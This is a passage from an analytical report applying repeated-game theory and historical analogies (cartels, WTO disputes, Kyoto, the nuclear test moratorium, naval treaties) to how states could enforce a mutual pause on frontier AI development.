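After a timely detection in Gan's game, the victim either restarts or keeps waiting. The violator is committed to advancing, so the two states can't return to the pause. This assumption rules out renegotiation, which Gan lists among the things the game doesn't solve.

Suppose the states could return to the pause after a breach. The race is worth 1.0 to each state and the pause 2.5, before monitoring costs, so both would want to go back. A violator that got caught would then receive 2.5, the same as if it had complied, and one that escaped detection would receive 3.2. A state would therefore do better by cheating at any chance of detection below 100%. A 32% chance was enough to deter a breach only because the game forces a violator that gets caught into a race.

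The condition for a credible restart is therefore that the victim prefers racing to being left behind. A real victim could also try to get the violator to stop, and would probably try that first.

Other models leave even less room for a response. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, examines how the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. The developers decide once and for all, so none of them can punish another's breach. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, lets firms respond to news of a rival's progress and examines how the speed of monitoring affects the race. But firms that stop can't restart, so the model can't represent a pause enforced by the threat to resume.

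### Does a bigger catastrophe hold anyone back?

It seems natural that a state would be more careful if the possible catastrophe were worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that in a race this intuition is wrong. In his model, the state that deploys advanced AI first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to that state, and otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than coming second when

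πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels, leaving V > I/π. If I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, a state would deploy any system worth more than 2, although it should expect a loss on any system worth less than 12. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region because it raises the upper value but not the lower one.

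The size of the catastrophe cancels, but its probability still matters, since the prize must be larger before anyone deploys a less reliable system. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that Tan compares going first with going second and doesn't include mutual restraint as an option. In the running example, the comparison is between 3 − d₁ and −1 − d₁, which differ by 4 however dangerous racing is.

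Tan acknowledges that his model is about a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, who looked at states deciding whether to start racing. They found that restraint can be stable if the harm from an uncontrolled system outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan also describes a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike survives. There the harm from a catastrophe does affect the decision, and with the numbers above no state would strike for a prize worth less than 12. If the rival were keeping an agreement, AI would look much more like the nuclear case.

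Tan's argument therefore applies better to the victim of a breach than to a state thinking about committing one. The victim already faces a racing rival, and if its own programme would add little to the danger, it has strong reason to race too. Tan's pessimism about races thus makes the threat more credible. He adds that a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to go first, and this reason does grow with D. A government that has just caught its rival running a secret programme would find it easy to believe that its own engineers are more careful.

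Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assumed a similarly large prize but came to the opposite conclusion, that a state might gain little even if it won the race. They assumed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In that case, they argued, a rival might attack before the system was finished. If the developer lost control of the system, it would be powerful enough to defeat the developer too. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

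Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to restrain itself if the other does and to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. A state should then restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

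In a trust dilemma, forgiving a breach does no harm. A state would breach the agreement only because it feared that the other was already doing so, and both would be glad to stop once they had cleared up the misunderstanding. The victim's threat to race is credible, but the agreement doesn't depend on it.

I'm not convinced that both governments would see it this way. The payoffs reflect Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, and nobody has estimated them. A government that expected to control its system and avoid a war would still see racing alone as the best outcome. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that builds superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control, because it sees a 20% chance that its rival will build it if it doesn't. That state considers defeat as bad as extinction, and it would need a good deal of trust in the agreement to hold back.

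Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman that the prize could be enormous. They disagree about whether the winner would survive to enjoy it, and about whether mutual restraint is still available when a state makes its choice. In Tan's model, the choice also depends on the loser's share of the prize. As that share approaches half, the prize needed to make states rush to deploy grows without limit, because coming second is then about as good as coming first.

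### Why a large lead can weaken the threat

The models so far have mostly treated the two states alike. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one to be ahead of the other. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without risk, while a win by a state that races carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They based the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

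Take their case where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about what the technology requires. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time if both make the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 33%. Let K be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. The states' expected payoffs are then:

| | If it pauses | If it races |
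|---|---|---|
| **Laggard, when the leader pauses** | 0.10 | 0.28 − 0.05K |
| **Leader, when the laggard races** | 0.67 − 0.05K | 0.77 − 0.15K |

The laggard is tempted to cheat if K is below about 3.7, but the leader races back only if K is below about 1. Between those two values, the laggard races and the leader does not race back. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it matches the middle row of the table at the start of this section.

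The leader holds back because its own racing would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to 15%. The risk is lower when only the laggard races because the laggard then wins just 33% of the time, and 15% of 33% is about 5%. Between equals, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, so the risk is already about 12% and a second racer adds only three points. Racing back is then worthwhile until K reaches about 8.9, while cheating stops being worthwhile at about 1.6. So whenever K is low enough to tempt one equal to cheat, the other is willing to race back.

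In this model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning has nothing to gain by cheating, so the laggard needs deterring. But the leader's threat to race is also the least believable, because it has a good chance of winning safely without racing, and racing would triple the danger. This is the reverse of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the victim could race to catch up at no extra risk.

Roussel and colleagues are hopeful about a moratorium because they think people are taking the danger of losing control more seriously, which makes a moratorium more attractive to each state. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and summits from 2023 to 2025, which show more about public concern than about what governments would give up. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.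 The paper's formulas also suggest that progress toward a moratorium could be uneven, because as K rises from a low level, a state with a large lead stops being willing to race in response to cheating well before its rival stops being tempted to cheat.

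## Can the violator be made to compensate the victim?

In penance, the violator holds back while the victim races. The victim gains by carrying out this punishment, so penance avoids the main weakness of the threat to race.

In 1983 Joseph Farrell conjectured that players who could renegotiate would be left racing each other permanently. Van Damme (1986) proved in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. A reviewer of the version published in 1989 called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

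### A year of penance

In the running example, one year of penance is enough. Both states restrain until one of them cheats. The following year, the violator restrains and the victim races. If the violator does restrain that year, both restrain from then on. If it races instead, the penance starts again the next year. In Farrell and Maskin's version, a victim that fails to race is punished instead of the violator.

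The violator gets −1 during the penance and 2 in every later year. The victim gets 3 and then 2. Their average payoffs from the start of the penance are

violator: (1 − δ)(−1) + 2δ = 3δ − 1

victim: 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

A state that is keeping the agreement must have no reason to cheat. Cheating raises its payoff by 1 this year and lowers it by 3 next year, from 2 to −1. It therefore complies if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

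The violator must also be willing to serve the penance. If it refuses and races while the victim races, it gets 0 this year instead of −1. But it then has to serve the penance next year, getting −1 instead of 2. It again gains 1 now and loses 3 next year, so it serves the penance if δ ≥ 1/3.

Finally, the victim must want to carry out the punishment. It does, because racing alone gives it its best possible year. For any δ below 1, punishing gives the victim 3 − δ, which is more than the 2 it would get from immediate restraint. So if the violator apologises and proposes to return to restraint at once, the victim does better to refuse.

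So penance works at the same discount factors as grim trigger. At δ = 1/3, the violator's payoff from penance is 0, the same as in a permanent race. For more patient states, penance is much milder than a permanent race. With δ = 0.9, a state that cheats and then serves its penance gets 18.3, compared with 20 for complying and 3 for cheating under grim trigger. Penance is therefore a smaller deterrent, but it is enough. An innocent state punished after a false alarm also loses only 3, instead of the whole agreement.

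### Penance without a credible threat to race

Penance can work even when the victim would rather restrain than race against a racing rival, as in the previous section's example, where racing alone is worth 2.5, restraining alone −1.5 and mutual racing −2.

During penance, though, the victim races while the violator holds back. The victim gets 2.5, more than the 2 it gets from mutual restraint, and the violator gets −1.5. The violator has no reason to refuse, because racing against the victim would get it −2. A breach gains the violator 0.5 and loses it 3.5 a year later, so penance deters a breach if δ ≥ 1/7.

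This result depends on what each state expects the other to do. The victim races because it expects the violator to stop, and the violator stops because it expects the victim to race. If the violator could convince the victim that it would keep racing whatever happened, the victim would hold back and the violator would get 2.5. The game has become chicken, where whoever commits first has the advantage. Under penance, the two states agree that the violator should give way, but a violator whose secret programme is already running may be better placed to commit first.

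### What would an AI power hand over?

In the most literal form of penance, the violator stops its frontier training while the victim catches up. Fudenberg and Koh studied a pacing strategy that works this way, although they don't describe it as compensation. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed at which safety advances, or stops completely, until its rival catches up.

Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and one firm races in secret for a year while the other keeps to the speed of safety. If the leader then slows to the speed of safety while the follower races, the follower catches up in a year. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in six months. In the model, the follower's catching up adds no danger.

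The leader doesn't always wait for the follower. If safety is far behind, it prefers to race on and keep its lead, and in some cases it races a little further before stopping. It also behaves the same way whether it got ahead by cheating or by luck, so the follower gets nothing beyond the chance to catch up. This can be enough to deter cheating in the model because a firm that outruns safety shares the risk it creates. A state that cared less about that risk would have to end up worse off than if it had never cheated, so its penance would have to continue after the other side had caught up.

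A violator could also surrender some of its AI chips to the victim, which would slow its programme and give the victim something it wants. Destroying the chips would slow the violator just as much but would help the victim only by improving its relative position. Opening secret sites to inspectors would reduce the violator's secrecy and make its next breach easier to find. This would benefit the victim, but the violator may have offered it anyway in return for forgiveness.

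The violator could also share its results, such as the trained model or the methods behind it. The victim could then catch up without its own frontier training run, which might be the most dangerous part of penance. But a second government would then have the system, and if accidents or theft become more likely with each copy, sharing the model could be worse than letting the victim fall behind. Sharing safety research doesn't have this problem, but the violator would give up much less.

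### Paying instead of racing

Compensating the victim with money is even safer than a penance year, because a payment moves value from one state to the other without either having to race. In the dangerous example above, mutual restraint is worth 4 a year to the two states together, while the penance year is worth only 1.

Two states that could make such payments would probably renegotiate the penance itself. In the original running example, the violator gets 3 less in the penance year than it would under restraint, and the victim gets 1 more. Both would therefore prefer immediate restraint plus any payment to the victim worth between 1 and 3. This renegotiation does little harm if the payment is large enough. With δ = 0.9, a payment one year after the breach must be worth at least 1.11 to cancel the gain from cheating, and a victim that bargained badly might accept slightly less.

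The payment must be larger when breaches often go unnoticed. If a breach has only a one-in-three chance of being discovered, the payment must be at least 3.3. The violator would rather serve a year of penance than pay that much, so the penance threatened for refusing must last longer than a year.

Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, showed that a fine alone can't punish the violator. If the victim keeps restraining itself while it waits for the money, the violator can race and pay nothing, which gives it 3 that year however large the fine is. In their equilibria, the violator pays while the victim does something that hurts the violator, such as racing. Patient parties can then sustain any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, and the agreement passes even Farrell and Maskin's strong test. A real victim might not need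 to race if it could demand payment first and resume restraint afterwards.

Payments also help with the cautious victim, who values racing alone at only 1.5 and so would rather forgive than punish. If the violator pays the victim 0.5 on top of the year of penance, the victim gets 2, just enough to meet Farrell and Maskin's conditions.

It is difficult to find anything valuable enough to compensate the victim with. Baliga and Evans assume that in every period each party has transferable wealth worth more than three times the largest payoff in the game. That is reasonable for two firms arguing over a supply contract, but a government that thinks advanced AI will decide who dominates the century has no transferable wealth close to that amount.

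### Cartels that made their members pay

Illegal cartels are a useful comparison because they can't ask a court to enforce their agreements. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the world's largest producers of citric acid divided the market from 1991 to 1995. Each firm reported its sales every month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that sold more than its share one year had to buy citric acid the next year from firms that had sold less than theirs. In November 1991 the cartel decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from its rival Archer Daniels Midland, and it apparently did.

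The five big producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, had a similar rule in their cartel, which also lasted until 1995. Because the price was above cost, each purchase transferred profit to the seller while looking like ordinary trade. A much older example is the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

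These payments followed automatically from the sales figures, so nobody had to prove bad faith. An AI agreement could copy this by charging for each unit of computing power above the limit, at least for small overruns a state was willing to admit.

But a party that has to pay for what it reports has a reason to report less. The lysine producer Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read: "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, firms report honestly because the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. This works only if demand is steady enough for a low total to look suspicious. The closest equivalent for AI would be a reliable count of each country's chips, which could be compared with what the country says it is using them for.

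It is also unclear what made the firms pay. In the model, collusion ends forever if a firm refuses, which is grim trigger again. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that a temporary price war would also work, but they found little evidence that real cartels discussed how to punish a refusal. Even the steel agreement didn't specify what would happen to a country that refused to pay.

The evidence that compensation helps is suggestive. In a related model where firms can see each other's sales but not prices, *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* found that punishing all firms alike can't sustain any collusion, but compensation from firms that sell too much can. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* looked at 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. Those with reports and payments didn't last significantly longer than the others. Once the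 paper corrected for which cartels chose such schemes, its results were consistent with the schemes helping. The data exclude undiscovered cartels, which may have been the best run.

### How the United States paid Brazil

States have sometimes paid to avoid punishment too. In 2002 Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American subsidies were pushing down the price of cotton. Brazil won, but it considered the changes the United States then made inadequate, and in 2009 arbitrators set out how much it could retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service, Brazil announced measures against up to $829.3 million of American trade for the year starting in April 2010. Up to $268.3 million of this could be outside trade in goods, for example by suspending American patents and copyrights.

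Brazil had reasons not to carry this out. Its manufacturers feared that tariffs would make the American inputs they needed more expensive. Just before the measures were due to begin, the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farming, and Brazil held off.

The payment was about 18% of the retaliation Brazil had announced. That fits the bargaining logic above, because a victim that would hurt itself by retaliating will settle for less. But Brazil's threat was credible enough to get it a good deal of money.

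The United States cut the payments in September 2013 and stopped them in October, having paid nearly $496 million. Agri-Pulse's *U.S., Brazil reach agreement ending decade-old cotton dispute* reported that Brazil then renewed its threat. Congress rewrote the cotton programme in 2014, and that October the United States agreed to make a final payment of $300 million, according to the US trade representative's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014). Brazil gave up its right to retaliate.

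Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* criticised the United States for buying the right to keep breaking the rules. Brazil could accept money for lower cotton prices because the harm was mostly commercial. But if a state could pay for permission to keep a secret AI programme running, the danger would remain after the victim was compensated, so the violator would have to stop as well as pay.

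The payments also left out everyone else the subsidies had harmed. The two governments acknowledged that the subsidies had injured other developing countries, but those countries had never brought cases (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Similarly, countries outside a US–China agreement would share the danger from a breach and might get nothing from the settlement.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had something close to a formal penance. For every ton by which a country exceeded its emissions limit for 2008–12, it owed 1.3 tons of further cuts in the next period, which included a 30% penalty. These cuts would benefit the countries that had complied.

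The economist Scott Barrett pointed out in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (2002) that the rule essentially asked violators to punish themselves. Canada had agreed to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 30% above that target, and the government had given up on reaching it, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it left a year later without serving the penalty.

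In the theory, a violator does its penance because the victim will race until it does. Kyoto had no equivalent threat, since no other country was going to raise its own emissions until Canada complied. Canada also lost very little by leaving.

Barrett contrasted this with the dispute over the tariffs the United States imposed on steel imports in 2002. The WTO ruled against the tariffs, and the European Union prepared its own on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Europe had a reason to punish, and the United States had too much to lose from leaving the WTO. Even so, Barrett thought the long delay before retaliation probably explained why the United States had found it worthwhile to break the rules.

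In the 1990s Barrett also studied which environmental treaties could survive renegotiation, and found that survival gets harder as more countries join. For example, suppose each country's emissions cut costs it 5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. With 20 countries, full cooperation is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to each. If the other 19 punish a violator by stopping their cuts for a year while it alone keeps cutting, each of them gets only 1, so they would all rather forgive it and resume full cooperation. They would be willing to punish only if the treaty had at most six members, and with six members full cooperation is worth just 1 to each.

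One solution is to let only a few countries punish. If five of the 20 stop cutting, each saves 5 and loses 5 in benefits, so they are no worse off. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would avoid the problem because there would be only one victim. The problem would return if several more countries with frontier programmes joined, because they would endanger one another by racing.

### Holding out against a violator that refuses

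Canada could leave with little loss, but an AI power that refused to do penance would face a racing rival, which should make it more willing to cooperate. Refusing could still be a good bargaining tactic, because a year of racing also hurts the victim. The table shows each state's payoff with δ = 0.9, counting from the year after the breach.

| What happens after the breach | Violator's total | Victim's total | Victim's total if the violator first refuses for a year |
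|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate forgiveness | 20 | 20 | – |
| One year of penance | 17 | 21 | 18.9 |
| Two years of penance | 14.3 | 21.9 | 19.7 |
| Three years of penance | 11.9 | 22.7 | 20.4 |
| Permanent race | 0 | 0 | – |

With one year of penance, the victim gains only 1 by insisting on it rather than forgiving, even if the violator gives in straight away. If the violator holds out for a year, the victim gets 18.9, compared with 20 from forgiving immediately. The victim should therefore insist only if it thinks there is more than about a 52% chance that the violator will give in straight away. With two years of penance, that threshold falls to about 13%. With three, the victim would rather race for a year and then collect compensation than forgive.

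A longer penance makes it harder to persuade the victim to end the punishment early, but the violator must still prefer serving the penance to racing forever. This limits the penance to ten years at a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and to one year at δ = 0.5, a value that might describe a government that expects the outcome of AI development to be decided soon.

Pride could shorten it further. Baliga and Evans mention that a violator facing a very lopsided punishment might refuse it as unfair, even if refusing left it worse off. They answer that a violator can hardly complain of unfairness after breaking an agreement it entered voluntarily. That might not persuade a great power whose rival had just demanded that it fall behind. A government could probably sell a joint research programme or a purchase of equipment to its public more easily than an admission of guilt, even if the cost was the same.

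### Who decides that there was a breach?

Because the victim gains from penance, a state has a reason to claim to be a victim. In the running example, a state gets 2 from restraint and 3 from a successful accusation. If the accuser's word were enough to trigger penance, a state would gain by making a false accusation every year.

If the accused state believes it is innocent, it will see its rival's racing as the first breach. Both then race, each convinced that only it is entitled to. Farrell and Maskin deal with two simultaneous violations by naming in advance which player will be punished, but they assume that both players know exactly what each has done.

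The WTO handles this with panels that neither side controls, but they are slow. Brazil waited seven years from its cotton complaint to the decision on how much it could retaliate. In Gan's main example, the leader's response window starts at only 12 months. An AI tribunal would have to rule within a small part of that time, using evidence that the accuser might not want to reveal because it came from spies.

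### When the lead can't be given back

All of this assumes that the violator will still need the agreement when compensation is due. A violator with a small lead can easily give it back by waiting for its rival to catch up or by sharing what it learned. But if its secret programme has produced a system that can disable its rival's data centres, it can ignore any demand for compensation.

The two states could reduce this problem by putting up a deposit when they sign, for example by storing some of their chips in a third country. The victim could then collect compensation without the violator's cooperation, which would have helped in the Canadian case. A deposit would do less to deter a government that expected its breach to win the race outright, since that government would be willing to lose the deposit.

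## Could a short, limited return to racing be enough?

Compensation works only if the violator cooperates in its own punishment, by holding back or by paying. A punishment phase requires less cooperation. After a breach, both states race for a fixed period, say two years, and then return to restraint. Neither has to trust the other while they race, and a mistake doesn't permanently end the agreement.

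The theory behind a short return to racing comes from the study of price wars. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when customers happen to buy less. So the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a set number of periods and then resume their restraint.

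A firm considering cheating must weigh the extra profit against a higher chance of starting a price war. If the wars are long enough, no firm cheats. Wars still break out, because demand sometimes falls on its own. In this model price wars sustain the cartel, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

### How long must the race last?

Governments that watch each other's data centres also have to rely on imperfect evidence. Call it an alarm when the evidence is strong enough to start a punishment phase. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a year when both states comply, and h the chance in a year when one of them cheats. After an alarm, both race for N years. In this report's notation, Green and Porter's equation for the value of the agreement is

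V = C + δ[(1 − f)V + fP], with P = R(1 − δᴺ)/(1 − δ) + δᴺV.

V is a state's total discounted payoff from the start of a year of restraint. P is its payoff from the start of a punishment phase, which consists of N years of racing and then the restored agreement. Solving for V gives

V = R/(1 − δ) + (C − R)/(1 − δ + fδ(1 − δᴺ)).

The first term is the value of a permanent race, and the second is the value the agreement adds. Frequent false alarms and long punishments both reduce the second term.

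A state that cheats for one year gains T − C and raises the chance of an alarm from f to h. It has no reason to cheat if

(h − f) × δ(V − P) ≥ T − C.

As before, C = 2, T = 3 and R = 0, with δ = 0.95. Suppose an alarm goes off in 5% of years when both comply and in 50% of years when one cheats. The gain from cheating is 1, so the expected loss in the middle column has to be at least 1.

| Response to an alarm | Expected loss from cheating | Average yearly value of the agreement |
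|---|---|---|
| One year of racing | 0.82 | 1.91, if the states complied |
| Two years | 1.53 | 1.83 |
| Three years | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| Racing forever (grim trigger) | 8.77 | 1.03 |

A return to racing has to last two years to deter a breach, because one year is too short. Grim trigger is a far stronger deterrent than necessary, and it badly hurts both states because a false alarm ends the agreement after 20 years on average.

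Even the best-designed joint punishment has a cost. An alarm has to hurt enough to put off a cheat, and honest states suffer the same harm whenever the alarm is false. As long as the punishment hits both states alike, permanent restraint can't average more than

C − (T − C) × f/(h − f),

which is 1.89 here. The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula, so more patience wouldn't raise the limit. Better evidence would. Suppose the analysts waited for stronger proof, so that they raised a false alarm in only 1% of honest years but caught a cheat only 30% of the time. Two years of racing would still be just enough to deter a breach, and the agreement would average 1.96. The stricter alarm misses more cheating, but it's the better one, because a cheat is now 30 times as likely to set it off as an honest state instead of 10 times.

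So far we have assumed that racing only wastes time and money. Suppose each year of it also carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both states with 0 from then on. With two-year races, the value of the agreement falls to about 1.70. But the danger also helps to deter cheating, so one year of racing is now enough, and the shorter race brings the value back up to 1.83. Each false alarm would still expose both states to a 5% chance of catastrophe when neither had done anything wrong. The payoff of 0 also treats a catastrophe as no worse than an endless race, an assumption few governments would accept.

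### Punishing a breach that nobody committed

In this equilibrium neither state ever cheats, so both know that every alarm is false. They are supposed to race for two years anyway.

Green and Porter asked why firms with a perfect record wouldn't just ignore a low price. They answered that the firms all understand what the price wars are for. If low prices had no consequences, firms would gain by cheating and the restraint would collapse. This explains why they can't make a habit of forgiving, but it's a less convincing reason not to forgive just this once. In the example, racing for two years and then returning to restraint is worth 33.0 to each state, while returning immediately is worth 36.6. Both would rather skip the race, so this punishment fails Farrell and Maskin's test, just as grim trigger does. It could survive under Pearce's theory, where the parties reject a fresh start if the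 same argument for ending the punishment early could be made again next time.

A short race at least makes forgiveness less tempting. Calling it off gains each state 3.6, compared with 20.5 under grim trigger. The states could also call off about a third of the races at random and still deter cheating. But they wouldn't choose at random, because they would let off any state that looked innocent, and every state looks innocent after years of compliance.

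Real governments are never certain that an alarm is false. Suppose that before the alarm, the victim put the chance that its rival was cheating that year at 10%. With the alarm rates above, it should now put the chance at 53%, and it might well be angry enough to race. If it started at 1%, it should now put the chance at 9%. So when the agreement has worked well, the victim will find a breach harder to believe and be more tempted to ignore the alarm.

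### Does everyone have to suffer?

Green and Porter's firms all sell the same product at the same price, so even if they suspected one firm, the others couldn't punish only that firm. AI powers are in a better position, because a suspicious data centre is on a particular state's territory. If the two states agree on who cheated, they can use penance instead of joint racing. When a false alarm leads to two years of joint racing, each state loses 4, for a total of 8 before discounting. When it leads to a year of penance, the accused state loses 3 and its rival gains 1, for a combined loss of 2.

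The case for joint racing is that it works when the states can't agree on who cheated. Unlike penance, it benefits neither state, so neither has much reason to falsely claim that the other cheated.

Both governments have to know that the punishment has been triggered. Every firm in Green and Porter's model sees the same price, but governments keep their intelligence to themselves. If only one government has seen the satellite pictures, the other will see its response as an unprovoked breach, and neither will know when the punishment phase is supposed to end. A shared electricity meter or a count of chips by joint inspectors would be a better trigger than a spy's report.

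### Did price wars hold a railway cartel together?

Economists have tested this theory most thoroughly on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. American law still allowed such cartels at the time. The committee's manager, Albert Fink, announced an official price and paid people to count the wagons leaving Chicago, so each railway knew how much the others carried, but not whether they were giving customers secret discounts.

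Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained railway prices. The railways seemed to switch between colluding and competing. Ellison's (2022) slides, *Dynamic Competition*, report that price wars took up about 28% of the weeks by Porter's estimates. In the accompanying lecture, Ellison said the average price was about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railways cooperated and 16 cents when they didn't, and he counted between 8 and 11 price wars.

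The cartel could evidently recover from a price war. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, break down Porter's estimates by year. The cartel was stable for only half of 1881 but held in every week of 1883. It was again stable for half of 1885, then for all 16 weeks of 1886 in the data.

It is less clear whether the wars deterred cheating. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) examined what started them and found "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. Wars came in unbroken stretches, as the theory predicts, and they were somewhat more likely to begin after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, but this link was weak. Ellison said in the lecture that a railway that won an extra 10% of the market by cheating would raise the chance of a war by only a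 few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. He found signs that some railways did cheat.

Fink may have been too slow to punish, or the records may not show what he was reacting to. About ten price wars are too few to tell. Mariuzzo and Walsh added data on grain prices and found that unexpected price movements in New York set off the unstable periods, while unusual market shares did not. This is close to Green and Porter's model, in which firms punish one another for bad luck in the market.

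The railways show that rivals can fight and reconcile repeatedly, but two AI powers would find this harder. No railway could gain a permanent lead over the others through a few weeks of low prices, and a price war never threatened anyone's life.

### The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962

A closer parallel is the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed from November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. Each country announced its own pause, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first few days. President Eisenhower said this released the United States from its pledge, but he chose to keep it for the time being. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, provided it gave notice. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

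On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest anyone has ever exploded. It must have begun preparing before the announcement. The United States held an underground test within about two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962. President Kennedy had announced the atmospheric series in March and offered to call it off if the Soviet Union signed a test ban first. The Soviet Union didn't sign, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

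With hindsight this looks like a punishment phase of just under two years. But nobody had planned it that way, and testing stopped for other reasons as well. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and people worldwide were worried about radioactive fallout. The negotiators had also been unable to agree on how to inspect for underground tests, and they avoided the problem by leaving those tests legal. The race ended in a different agreement, which covered less than the moratorium had but was much easier to check.

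Kennedy drew two lessons that would apply to AI. He said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. And to win the Senate's support for the 1963 treaty, he promised to keep the laboratories and test sites ready to resume testing quickly. A state that plans to answer a breach by racing likewise has to keep its engineers and chips ready during the years of restraint, which makes restraint more expensive and cheating easier.

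Both sides kept what they had learned from their tests. The Soviet Union broke a promise, learned whatever it could from more than 50 explosions, and could still join the treaty two years later. This episode provides no evidence that a short race deters cheating.

### A bigger battleship, up to a point

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 came closer to limiting the punishment in advance. Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship over 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so the treaty included an escalator clause, which let members exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty built a larger ship. They could exceed it only as far as their security required, and only after notifying and consulting one another.

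In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the limit. Japan refused to answer. They invoked the clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

The clause did not stop Japan, which had already begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. A limited response can fall well short of an unlimited breach, especially when the breach is secret. The new limit was meant to stay in place, so the clause provided no way to return to 35,000 tons. The treaty also had little time to work, since Europe was at war by September 1939.

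The clause did keep the members from racing one another. They raised their limits together by an agreed amount, and none of them could use Japan as an excuse to build whatever it liked. They also treated Japan's refusal to answer as reason enough to act, without waiting for proof of what it was building. An AI agreement could borrow both ideas by raising the limit by a fixed step when a state refuses an inspection.

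### What would keep an AI race short?

A time limit wouldn't be enough. In Gan's model, the chips that states add during a pause double their research capacity every year. With his illustrative values, a developer at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His equations imply that it would need only about 11 months after a one-year pause, and about six and a half after a two-year pause. A one-year race that seemed modest when the states signed could therefore give them enough time to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

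Progress also speeds up during the race. Without a pause, Gan's developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and 3 months to cover the second. He assumes the second half contains three-quarters of the danger. An extra month could therefore add little danger at the start of a race but a great deal near the end, so limiting how far the states may go would be safer than limiting how long they may take. They could, for example, allow each other one training run of a fixed size above the old limit.

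A capped race is a milder punishment than a full-speed one, so it would have to last longer, but in theory it works at least as well. Suppose a capped race is worth 1 a year to each state, compared with 0 for a full-speed race. In the alarm example without the risk of catastrophe, two years of capped racing would not deter a breach but three would, and the agreement would average 1.88, slightly more than with two years at full speed.

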